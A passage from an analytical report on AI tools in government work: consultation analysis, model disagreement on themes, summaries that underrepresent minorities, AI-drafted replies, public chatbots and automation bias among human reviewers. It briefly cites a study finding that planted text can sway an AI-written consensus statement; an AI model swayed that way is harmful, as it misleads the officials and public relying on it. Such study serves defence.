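The Pathways to Work reviewers, like the Scottish ones, started from the tool's labels. People who check a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. If that happened here, some of the agreement between tool and reviewer came from reviewers accepting labels they would not have chosen on their own.

Anchoring could even make the tool seem closer to people than people are to each other. Suppose that reviewers accept the tool's labels without really judging them for a share *a* of answers, and judge the rest independently. Suppose also that the tool is exactly as good as a person, so that any two independent readings match with the same probability *m*. Then:

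tool and reviewer match = m + a × (1 − m)

two reviewers match = m + a² × (1 − m)

The second formula contains a² because the suggestion makes two reviewers match only if both accept it. A fraction is always larger than its own square, so the tool would appear to beat the human yardstick although it reads no better than a person. If reviewers accepted 30 percent of the labels automatically and independent readings matched 62 percent of the time, the results would be:

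tool and reviewer: 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.38 ≈ 73 percent

two reviewers: 0.62 + 0.09 × 0.38 ≈ 65 percent

These are the published figures. The match doesn't prove that anchoring happened, because two adjustable numbers can fit many pairs of results, but it does mean the test can't distinguish a tool that reads better than a person from one that reads equally well and influences its checkers.

An earlier and much smaller test, described in DSIT's record, seems to have avoided the problem. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, apparently without seeing the tool's labels, and a senior adviser decided which themes were correct. The tool matched the senior adviser 62 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 73 percent for the two advisers, who matched each other 62 percent of the time. The advisers also made procedural errors, such as skipping an answer, in about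 2.5 percent of cases, while the tool made none. On this evidence the tool was slightly worse than an experienced official, but still useful at a four-hundredth of the cost.

Another weakness of the Pathways to Work comparison is that the 0.710 figure comes from the double review, while the 0.816 figure comes from the single review, which took place after experts had given more feedback on the themes. Clearer themes would probably have helped two people agree with each other too, but nobody measured that.

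The campaign answers show how much scores can change between phases. In the double review, the tool's F1 with the two reviewers was about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers. In the single review it was 0.86. This rise is about four times the gap between 0.816 and 0.710 that the main claim is based on. The Incubator calls the results "sufficiently encouraging" but does not explain the rise. It could have come from better themes, different reviewers, or reviewers who had begun to accept the tool's output. The low scores in the double review at least suggest that those reviewers were willing to overrule the tool.

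Reviewers of the main answers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498, and spent longer on longer answers. But the median time was only 19 seconds, in which a reviewer had to read the answer, look through the list of themes and decide whether any were missing. The Incubator interprets the additions as a sign that people include themes more readily than the tool does. They could also mean that the tool misses themes and that hurried reviewers noticed only some of the omissions.

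A department could measure how strongly the tool's suggestions affect reviewers by giving some of them the same answers with no boxes ticked, then comparing their choices with those of reviewers who had seen the tool's labels. At a minute each, 500 answers would take one person a little over eight hours.

### Small themes and people who fit none

The Incubator's main defence, as in Scotland, is that the corrections hardly affected the ranking of themes. In Pathways to Work, themes moved by half a place on average, none moved more than three places, and only four of 140 moved more than two. This is good evidence that the tool and the reviewers would have given ministers a similar picture of the most common views. Anchoring may have made these changes look slightly smaller, since it would have prevented some corrections.

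The comparison leaves out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of the answers to a question. The Incubator excluded these themes because a few answers can move a rare theme many places in the ranking. That is statistically sound, but in a consultation with 100,000 answers, a theme just under the cutoff could represent almost 5,000 people. A consultation also isn't a vote, so twelve people who explain that a new form can't be completed with a screen reader may give officials more useful information than 12,000 who dislike the policy. The Scottish comparison had no such cutoff, which may be one reason some of its themes moved further.

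Reviewers also marked 4.5 percent of the 70,738 Pathways to Work answers, or about 3,200, as "None of the above", meaning they made a substantive point that no theme covered. The Incubator takes this low figure as reassurance that the list missed nothing common, but the evaluation does not describe what these answers were about. They may have raised thousands of unrelated points, or a few hundred may have asked for the same thing. The tool could not use this label, so when it maps answers that nobody reviews, it can't flag a point that the list has missed.

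The consultation was about disability benefits, so the Incubator also tested whether the tool worked worse for disabled people, and found that it did not. F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not, and the shares marked "None of the above" were 4.41 and 4.39 percent. Reviewers worked from the same pre-ticked boxes, but anchoring would hide a difference only if they missed more of the tool's mistakes in one group than in the other. A more important limit is that the survey had only one yes-or-no question about disability, so people with a learning disability, who may write in ways the model classifies less accurately, are grouped with people who have a bad back.

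### Whose answers a person still reads

The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports receiving 50,114 responses, about 96 percent of them through four pressure-group campaigns. Water companies, regulators and charities often sent long documents that did not follow the questionnaire, and policy experts read those individually. Consult helped find themes in the written answers to the questionnaire, including campaign answers to matching questions.

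Having experts read the long submissions is a defensible use of scarce time, since a regulator's submission may contain evidence that nobody else has. But it means that organisations with staff to write a long document got an expert reader, while a member of the public who filled in the form, as the government had asked, probably did not. The tool sorted the answers in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can only have checked a sample.

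The sorting did bring out views that the form did not list. One question offered a list of priorities for the water system, and 361 people explained why they had chosen "other". The most common theme, in 19 percent of the explanations, was nationalisation. A tool that finds themes in what people write can recover a request that a questionnaire left out.

DSIT promised in May 2025 that officials would always review the themes and how the tool sorted responses into them. How much they will review is unclear. The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every answer once they had more confidence in the mapping. If officials spent 19 seconds on each of the 23 million answers that arrive in a year, the work would take about 16,400 working days of 7.4 hours. The true figure would be higher, because 19 seconds is a median and more than a fifth of reviews took over a minute. The government says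 Consult could save 75,000 days a year, but this is the entire current workload, so the estimate leaves no time for checking.

Members of the public seem to want people to stay involved. The innovation charity Nesta brought together 144 people in 18 small groups to discuss the tool and reported their views in its *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025). Two-thirds thought the tool would benefit consultations, and 85 percent chose human oversight as a safeguard that mattered to them. Participants wanted officials to check more answers for more important decisions, and doubted that a model would understand slang or sarcasm. Over three-quarters remained worried about people manipulating the model. They had some reason to worry, since Gudiño-Rosero found in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) that planted text can sway a consensus statement written by AI.

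### Four models read the same comments

The Department for Transport developed its own consultation tool with Google Cloud and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The tool runs on Google's Gemini, according to Horton's *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (2026), and the department has published a technical evaluation, *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*. The Incubator told Nesta that it can change the model behind Consult. The model that processes people's answers therefore depends on which department ran the consultation and when.

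*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of model matters, using comments to a US government agency. Federal agencies invite comments on proposed rules, and the comments become part of the official record that must support the final rule. Agencies have started to use language models to categorise these comments. The US health department, for example, has run a pilot in which people review the model's output.

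The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium read 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP, the main US food aid programme. For each comment, the models had to say whether the writer supported the rule and name the main argument in a word or two. On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves, all four models judged support correctly at least 92 percent of the time, however the researchers phrased the instructions.

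The models' themes were much less alike. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each found more than 230 themes on average, Llama found 162 and Mistral 137. After labels with similar meanings were grouped, all four models agreed on the theme of only 18 comments, or 1.4 percent. For 78 percent, they produced three or four different themes. Switching to another model changed the themes more than rewording the instructions did.

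In one comment, a convenience store worker who opposed the rule asked the agency not to require shops to display a set number of each product at all times, because fresh food would spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden", Gemini "inventory waste", and Llama and Mistral "small business impact". These labels are all reasonable, but none contains the request. An official who saw only "small business impact" might offer small shops more time to comply, which would not stop fresh food from spoiling.

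The 1.4 percent figure overstates the problem for a tool like Consult. Each model made up its own themes and could name only one argument per comment. If a comment made two good points, two models could pick different ones and both be right. Consult uses an agreed list of themes and allows several for each answer.

A second experiment came closer to that arrangement. The models had to choose from 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up for the same set of comments. All four agreed on 29.9 percent of comments, and the share to which they assigned three or four different themes fell from 78 to 12 percent. On another 49 percent, they split between two themes. Agreement with the researchers' labels was lowest for Mistral, at 41 percent, and highest for Gemini, at 70 percent, although all four still judged support correctly more than 90 percent of the time. An agency that tested its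 tool only on support and opposition would have found almost no difference between the models.

Najera and colleagues argue that the rubric hides disagreement without settling it. When a model files a comment that makes three arguments under one heading, nobody looking at the results can tell that it made three. A good reply is that an agency needs a manageable list of headings and its experts are the right people to write one. That reply is stronger if the agency treats the list as a policy choice, publishes it and records which comments fitted it badly.

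To find those comments, the researchers propose that an agency run several models, record which model gave each label, and have staff read the comments on which the models differ. In the rubric experiment, 266 of the 1,260 comments, or 21 percent, either had three or more themes or divided the models on whether the writer supported the rule. Staff could read that many, but they would also need to read some of the comments on which the models agreed, because four models can miss the same point.

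In a smaller study of 40 comments, one person labelled each comment before seeing any model's label, then looked at all the models' labels and could revise. The annotator changed 21 labels. Twelve of the new labels matched a reading that a model had already given, and the other nine were readings that neither the annotator nor any model had given at first. One annotator is very little evidence, but the order of work is worth copying because the annotator formed a view before seeing the models' suggestions, whereas Consult's reviewers saw the suggestion first.

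The study covers one fairly technical and repetitive set of comments, and the researchers' 150 labels reflect only one interpretation of them. The models might differ more or less on comments about a more divisive subject than they did on those about food stocking rules.

### Minority views in a group summary

Some offices will skip the themes and ask a model to summarise all the responses directly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models do this, using DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions from 3,000 Americans on ten public questions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own view on one of the questions and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings to score many more summaries.

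To study minority views, researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about how AI changes people's lives. A gap of 0.08 corresponds to about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale people used for their ratings.

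People who felt they were in a minority often held fairly common views, so the researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. One such opinion was that tariffs were useful because they restarted conversations about race. These opinions also scored lower, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

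Even a fair summary would give a rare view less space. But Consult's dashboard at least lets an official find answers without a theme, while a single summary offers no such check. The scores also come from a model whose ratings correlate only moderately with people's, at about 0.48. The best of the general-purpose chatbots that the researchers tried as judges reached only about 0.20, so an office will learn little by asking a chatbot whether its summary is fair.

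Giving the models more opinions improved their summaries up to about 100, after which the scores levelled off. An office with 5,000 responses can't assume a model has used all of them just because they fit into its input.

Whether a summary leaves someone out can also depend on things unrelated to their argument. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then used the summaries to reconstruct what each speaker had said, and the researchers compared the reconstructions with the original speeches. This catches mistakes that ordinary measures of faithfulness can miss, such as attributing one speaker's opinion to another.

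Most of the models represented speakers in the middle of a debate worse than those at the beginning or end, and two small models often left them out. Speaking order affected GPT-5 the least. Speakers of languages with less text online, such as the smaller EU languages, were also represented worse. This was true even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so some of the loss may have happened in translation. Most models, including the two Claude models, covered left-of-centre parties more fully.

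DeliberationBank found that the order of opinions had no meaningful effect, perhaps because they were shorter than speeches. An office can check its own tool by shuffling the responses, summarising them again and comparing the two summaries.

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the effect of speaking order. Summarising each speech separately before combining the summaries reduced the effect in every model, but the gaps between languages and between parties remained. Each separate summary used fixed headings for the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. For consultation responses, the proposals heading would record what each person asked for.

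## Drafting and sending the answer

Somebody who responds to a consultation can expect only that officials will count the response, but a person who asks for something expects an answer. Suppose that a man writes to his council:

> I got a parking fine outside the hospital on 3 May. My wife had gone into labour and I couldn't leave her to move the car. Please cancel the fine. If you can't, may I pay it in two halves?

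The council has to decide whether to cancel the fine, insist on payment or accept two instalments, and whether to mention his right to appeal. Who makes those decisions depends on how the council produces its replies.

### Standard replies, drafts and chatbots

Many offices keep a library of standard replies, and software can match letters to them, as the Foreign Office's tool does when it marks an email for a standard reply. An official wrote each reply in advance, perhaps with a lawyer, so every word may be accurate. That official also decided what the reply would concede or refuse, long before this letter arrived and without imagining a man whose wife was in labour. The software decides only who receives which reply. Whoever compiled the library chose which situations to cover, and a letter about any other situation gets a reply written for a different one.

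A language model can instead draft a new reply for an official to edit and sign. The official formally decides what the reply says, but starts from a draft in which the model has already made those choices. If the draft ignores the man's question about instalments, the official will notice only by going back to his letter.

With a chatbot, no official sees the question before the answer goes out. Most public-service chatbots have no access to personal records, so they can't cancel a fine or refuse to, but they can still discourage people from asking. If the man asks whether councils ever cancel fines and the answer is "rarely", he may pay without writing. The answer depends on the officials who wrote the published guidance, the team that chose which subjects the chatbot may cover, and what the model selects from the guidance.

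### Correct answers that miss the request

Most people who write about parking fines probably want to know how to challenge one. If the system sends a standard reply explaining the procedure, it answers that common question. The reply could be entirely accurate and still be useless to this man, whose letter is his challenge.

Another reply might tell him that the council can cancel fines in exceptional circumstances. That is general guidance, but he asked for a decision. AI drafts may be prone to this fault. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 American studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one, GPT-4 answered 100 invented messages to cancer doctors, and its drafts contained less direct action and more education than the doctors' own replies. Such caution may be sensible in a model that can't examine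 the patient, but an official who signs a draft like this puts off a decision that only the official can make.

A reply can also close the case. If the council's software counts a letter as finished once an answer is sent, its records will show a prompt response while the man thinks someone is still considering his request. He would have to write again, and meanwhile the deadline for paying or appealing could pass.

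An office could catch all three faults by listing each request in the letter and finding the sentence in the reply that grants it, refuses it, or explains who will decide and when. The man made two requests, so a reply that doesn't address paying in halves is incomplete.

### How a draft influences the person who signs it

Most experiments on drafted replies come from medicine, because American hospitals adopted the tools early. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited GPT-4o's drafts for others, and for the rest typed instructions for GPT-4o to revise its draft.

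When the surgeons could edit the drafts directly, they changed only 34 of 144, or 23.6 percent. They kept some advice they would not have given themselves. One surgeon normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but kept the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong", so the patient would have received the model's recommendation under a surgeon's name.

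Another question was whether surgeons put a needle in the eye. The draft began with "No", which was wrong. One surgeon changed this to "Yes" and explained that some steps use needles. Another told the model to remove the first sentence, which removed the error but also the only direct answer to what may have been the patient's main fear.

The drafts also had clear benefits. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer was written, rated the AI-assisted ones as more accurate, more complete and less harmful. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven that surgeons had edited directly and five revised by instructing the AI. The answers written from scratch averaged only about 90 characters and often left out things a patient needed to know. A council whose officials send two-line replies might see a similar improvement.

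Drafts saved time too, but mostly when the surgeons did not change them. An answer took 52 seconds to write from scratch and 28 seconds on average with a draft. The drafts that surgeons changed took 50 seconds, so the unchanged ones must have taken about 21. An office that expects its staff to correct drafts carefully should therefore expect a smaller saving than the average suggests.

Clinicians in working hospitals are much less willing to use the drafts. In the live services that Hu and colleagues reviewed, average use was no higher than 20 percent. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians in a Dutch trial started from the draft for 529 of 919 replies. Only 227 of the replies sent, about a quarter of the total, kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. In one example, the draft advised waiting three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool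 sample. The clinician recommended four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

The difference probably comes from the questions. Sharma and colleagues used common questions with no individual patient behind them, so a general answer was often good enough. Real messages concern a particular person, whose clinician knows things that the draft lacks. Officials may likewise rewrite drafts about unusual cases and approve those that look routine, as the parking letter does if they miss the mention of the labour ward.

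Live services also offer no strong evidence that AI drafts save time. Hu and colleagues report no significant change in how long clinicians took to reply, and in one study they spent longer reading. Clinicians felt less burdened, though, and scored lower for work exhaustion. Some of the reading may be wasted. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare staff in New York whose software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that never received a reply.

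Sending drafts unread can be dangerous. In the study of messages to cancer doctors, about 7 percent of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if a doctor sent them unchanged. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but staff may then have less reason to check the drafts.

An office can find out what its drafts tend to leave out by comparing them with its own past replies. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) sorted the content of clinicians' replies into eight themes and 67 narrower types, which lets researchers compare drafts by substance instead of wording. Such comparisons can draw on a lot of evidence. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. A council's list of types might include granting a request, refusing it, giving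 a date, apologising and asking for a document. If officials gave a date in 60 percent of their old replies and the drafts do so in 20 percent, the tool is changing what the council commits to.

### Politer replies to the same requests

People often like the way AI writes to them. In *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, Zhang and Nie (2026) had GPT-4o reword both sides of 20 real exchanges from a Chinese website where people write to local leaders. Then 220 citizens rated officials' replies and 214 civil servants rated citizens' messages on five-point scales. Each person read three original texts and three reworded ones.

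Citizens rated the reworded replies higher on everything the survey measured. After adjusting for differences between participants, ratings rose by 0.34 points for politeness, 0.27 for trust in government, 0.24 for the feeling that the writer had been heard, and about 0.1 for clarity. The gains are modest, but rewording costs almost nothing, and a rude or muddled reply can put people off asking again.

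Satisfaction with the content of the reply also rose, by 0.28 points, although the model worked only from the official's original reply. Kinder wording apparently made people happier with much the same outcome. That is welcome when the answer is right, but when the answer misses the request, a warm tone might make the person less likely to complain, and the office would lose a chance to discover its mistake. Zhang and Nie's participants were rating replies to other people, so the study can't show how long the effect would last for someone who still has to pay a fine.

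GPT-4o's instructions also covered more than tone. Where appropriate, it was to reassure the citizen by outlining the steps officials were taking or setting clear expectations. If an official had written "we have noted your comments", the polished version could describe an investigation. An office using similar instructions would need to check that every promised step is real.

Civil servants found the reworded messages much politer and slightly easier to answer. Zhang and Nie had expected softer language to hide urgency and distress. Ratings fell by 0.07 for urgency and 0.11 for how much empathy a reply needed, but neither change was statistically significant. Zhang and Nie suggest that worries about AI flattening emotion may be overstated. But the results are also compatible with a small loss, which could matter to someone close to a triage tool's threshold.

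AI drafts were also consistently strong on empathy in the medical studies. In one survey covered by the review by Hu and colleagues, 1,455 patient advisers compared replies and preferred the AI-drafted ones. Telling them about the AI lowered their satisfaction slightly, but they still preferred the AI drafts and wanted to be told. In every study that compared length, AI drafts were considerably longer than human replies, which makes it easier for an official or a citizen to overlook a missing decision.

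### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that businesses would break the law if they followed some of its answers. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), these answers wrongly allowed employers to take a share of workers' tips, shops to refuse cash, and landlords to turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. The chatbot also got the minimum wage wrong.

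Nobody in city government had decided to allow any of these practices. The people most at risk were waiters and tenants rather than the chatbot's users, and they had no way of knowing why an employer or landlord thought the practice was legal. A wrong standard reply would at least have had an author, and the city could have found everyone who received it.

Kevin Kim, the official responsible for small businesses, was aware of the danger. In a panel discussion, he mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about refunds for bereaved travellers, which led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024).

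The city kept the chatbot online for almost two more years. It improved some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, and warned people not to treat the responses as legal advice. That left shopkeepers to check the answers themselves, though they had turned to the chatbot because the rules were hard to follow. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city took it down by 4 February, announcing that the test had ended.

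The journalists chose their own questions and were looking for failures, so their findings don't give an error rate. An office can't know how often its chatbot is wrong without also testing it on ordinary questions with known answers.

### A test built on 22,000 questions

The Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London, has built such a test for the UK. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the government's website. They had a language model write 22,066 questions about the pages from the point of view of people of different ages, incomes and regions, along with the expected answers. The researchers ran seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four OpenAI models on a sample of 500.

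Another model split each response into separate claims and checked whether the expected answer supported them. The score combines two measures:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the response

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose that the expected answer contains five facts, and a model makes ten claims, of which eight have support. Precision is 0.8, recall reaches its maximum of 1, and F1 is 0.89. These are the results for four of the 11 models when they received no example answers:

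| Model | Average score | Median score | Declined to answer | Extra claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median score than Claude but a lower average, because its bad answers were much worse. Its scores roughly fit a split in which 15 percent of responses scored close to zero and the rest close to 0.96. Someone who tried it a few times would probably be impressed, and might then trust it on a question it gets wrong.

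The models almost never declined to answer, and they buried the useful facts among extra claims. Claude made over 16 more claims per response than the expected answer contained. Giving the models three examples of the desired style shortened the responses of six models, but five of those six then scored lower.

Some of the errors could have lost people money or time. One small model gave the incorrect answer that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Another gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without checking the charity's legal form, which affects the deadline and which an official on the telephone would probably have asked about.

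The benchmark is poorly suited to detecting answers that miss the point. Its recall measure counts supported claims, not the facts they cover, so a response that repeated one of the five expected facts five times would score a perfect 1, even if the person needed one of the other four. The expected answers also came from a model, and people checked only a sample of 100, so a good response could lose points for being more complete than the expected one.

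The models answered from their training, without searching gov.uk, and stronger models have since replaced them. The results are a better guide to what people may have got from an ordinary chatbot in early 2026 than to what a government could build.

### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service has built a chatbot that uses only guidance published on GOV.UK. The Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,500 questions. Accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest tests to 90 percent. The latest version, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, answers 88 percent of questions within its scope.

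If the 90 percent applies to the questions that it answers, the two figures combine to:

0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79

So out of 100 people with suitable questions, about 79 would get a fully accurate answer, 12 would get none, and 9 would get an answer with something wrong or missing. The service counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, and says that the inaccurate ones often deal with only part of the question. If a letter makes two requests, like the one about the parking fine, a partial answer can miss one of them. The strict standard is a strength of the evaluation, since a looser one would have counted many of the inaccurate answers as successes.

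Unlike the models in the benchmark, GOV.UK Chat sometimes withholds answers. In the web pilot it gave some people no answer because of how they phrased their question, so the developers enabled it to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. This is probably the most useful change for people who struggle to describe what they want.

The pilot's evidence about satisfaction is weaker. The service reports that 73 percent of app users in a survey found the chatbot useful and 64 percent were satisfied. Its account of the app study lists only 45 survey responses, and these percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45. With so few responses, the true share of satisfied users could plausibly be from about 50 to 77 percent. Users waited an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer, which is slow for a website but much faster than a reply by post.

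Some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could see their records, which the service doesn't yet offer. Readers of the blog post announcing the results wanted much the same. In the comments, one was having trouble proving their identity to the companies register, another asked how to get a letter about a payment for their children, and a third wrote about a council tax discount. Staff publicly replied to only one of them, asking which service the person meant.

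The Government Digital Service plans to connect people to department staff within the chatbot, and is experimenting with AI that completes tasks for them. The United States is moving the same way. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) describes America.gov, a federal chatbot that opened in September 2026 with help from Google and draws on more than 29,000 official sources. It only provides information for now, but is due to support forms, applications and renewals from 2027. When a chatbot picks the nearest common question today, someone gets the wrong leaflet. If it picked forms the same way, it could put the tenant with the damp bedroom on the transfer list, although she wrote that she did not want to move.

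## Whether human review catches a misread letter

When critics ask what happens if software misreads a letter, public bodies usually answer that a person reviews the output. The Foreign Office says this about its mailbox, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) says it about its letter scanner. How much protection the review offers depends first on what the reviewer is shown.

Some reviewers, such as the operators who confirm each category in the Russian appeals system, see the machine's label next to the letter. Others read a summary and open the letter only if something looks odd. DWP's analytics team checks a daily list of letters the scanner flagged, while the rest stay in the normal queue. The table shows which mistakes each kind of reviewer could notice in the handling of the letter about the damp bedroom.

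| Mistake | Letter and label side by side | Summary only | Flagged letters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system files the letter under "transfer request" | Visible | Visible if the summary mentions the repair | Visible if the system flagged the letter |
| The system fails to flag it as urgent | Visible once somebody reaches the letter | Visible if the summary mentions the asthma | Invisible |
| The summary puts the boy in hospital | Visible | Invisible | Visible if the system flagged the letter and the reviewer opens it |
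| The summary omits the family's wish to stay | Visible | Invisible | Visible if the system flagged the letter and the reviewer opens it |
| A privacy filter deletes the asthma before the model reads the letter | Visible only in the original | Invisible | Probably invisible, since nothing else marks the letter as urgent |

Reading the letter next to the label is the best check, but it takes a lot of staff time. At a minute each, DWP's 25,000 letters a day would occupy 56 people full-time. A council that bought software to save that time will be tempted to rely on the summary. Even when a mistake is visible, a reviewer may still miss it.

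### Do officials follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it seen in fields such as aviation. People overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. An official who leaves an unflagged letter until next week may be making the first mistake, and one who accepts an incorrect label such as "transfer request" without reading further is making the second.

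Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

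The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made Dutch officials unusually alert to discrimination. An office elsewhere could check for selective adherence by comparing how often its staff overrule the tool on letters from different groups. If they rarely question a "not urgent" label on letters in poor English, they may be accepting it because it fits what they already believe about the writers.

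These experiments compared a machine's advice with a person's, so officials might still follow bad advice from either. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong advice with no advice. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance and varied how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

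Chatbot suggestions raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49 percent to 70 percent overall, and even a chatbot that was right only 53 to 73 percent of the time raised it to 57 percent. But the effect differed between correct and wrong suggestions. This table covers the 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
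|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

From these figures one can work out how often a chatbot must be right before it helps. If it is right on a share *x* of the easy questions, caseworkers do better with it than alone when:

85.4x + 29.7(1 − x) > 75.0, so x > 0.81

On hard questions, the same calculation gives x > 0.17. A mediocre tool can therefore help staff with cases they find difficult and still make them worse at cases they already handle well. The figure for easy questions is uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy. But experienced clerks often find it easy to work out what a letter asks for, and a wrong label could do the most damage in those cases.

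The caseworkers were also poor judges of the chatbot's accuracy. Their estimates had almost no correlation (0.04) with how accurate it really was. They reported following it about 70 percent of the time, and this did not change significantly with its quality. Managers should not count on staff to notice when a sorting tool gets worse. The caseworkers also sometimes trusted the chatbot too little. When every suggestion was correct, they still got just 65 percent of the hard questions right.

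The caseworkers had agreed not to look anything up, although at work they could have consulted the rules. In that respect they resembled officials who read a summary without the letter. Almost 37 percent also failed a test of whether they read the instructions carefully, which Gosciak and colleagues think may reflect the normal demands on caseworkers' attention.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) offers more encouraging evidence from real work at a child abuse hotline, where a fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and they had other information about the family to compare it with. The paper also cites earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks increase reliance on a machine, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

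Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. Staff who review letters could likewise disregard one that scores just below a threshold, even if they can see its score.

### Mistakes that people miss with the source on the screen

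Reviewers miss many errors even when they can see the source. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The table stayed on the screen, with a short guide to the rules below it. Workers caught 82 percent of the planted typing errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77 percent of planted errors where the number was real but came from the wrong year or row. They caught only 31 percent of planted errors that required an understanding of the rules to recognise.

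In a summary of the damp letter, "16 January" instead of "15 January" would be a typing error. Giving the date of the earlier repair as the deadline would be a real detail from the wrong place. Calling the case "routine" would break a rule, because the reviewer has to know that a child's asthma can turn damp into an emergency. Suppose that 100 misread letters contain 40 typing errors, 20 misplaced details and 40 errors about the rules. At Beck and colleagues' rates, reviewers would catch:

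40 × 0.82 + 20 × 0.77 + 40 × 0.31 ≈ 61

The mix is invented, but it illustrates a real difficulty. About 28 of the 39 errors that get through would concern the rules, including those that determine whether a child waits one day or three weeks. Officials who know the rules should catch more of these errors than online workers, though a temp in the post room might not.

The effort of making a correction also affects how many errors people catch. Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the other workers, both wrong and correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. But an office that cares most about missed errors should not let staff accept a label with one click while making them search a menu and write a reason to change it. It could ask them to choose the label from the list every time.

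Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth had no clear effect. People were no more careful when the first three figures were all wrong than when they were all right. The strongest predictor was attitude to AI. People who distrusted it caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. An office could assign sceptics to do the checking, but they would make some unnecessary corrections.

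### Review as a reason to buy the tool

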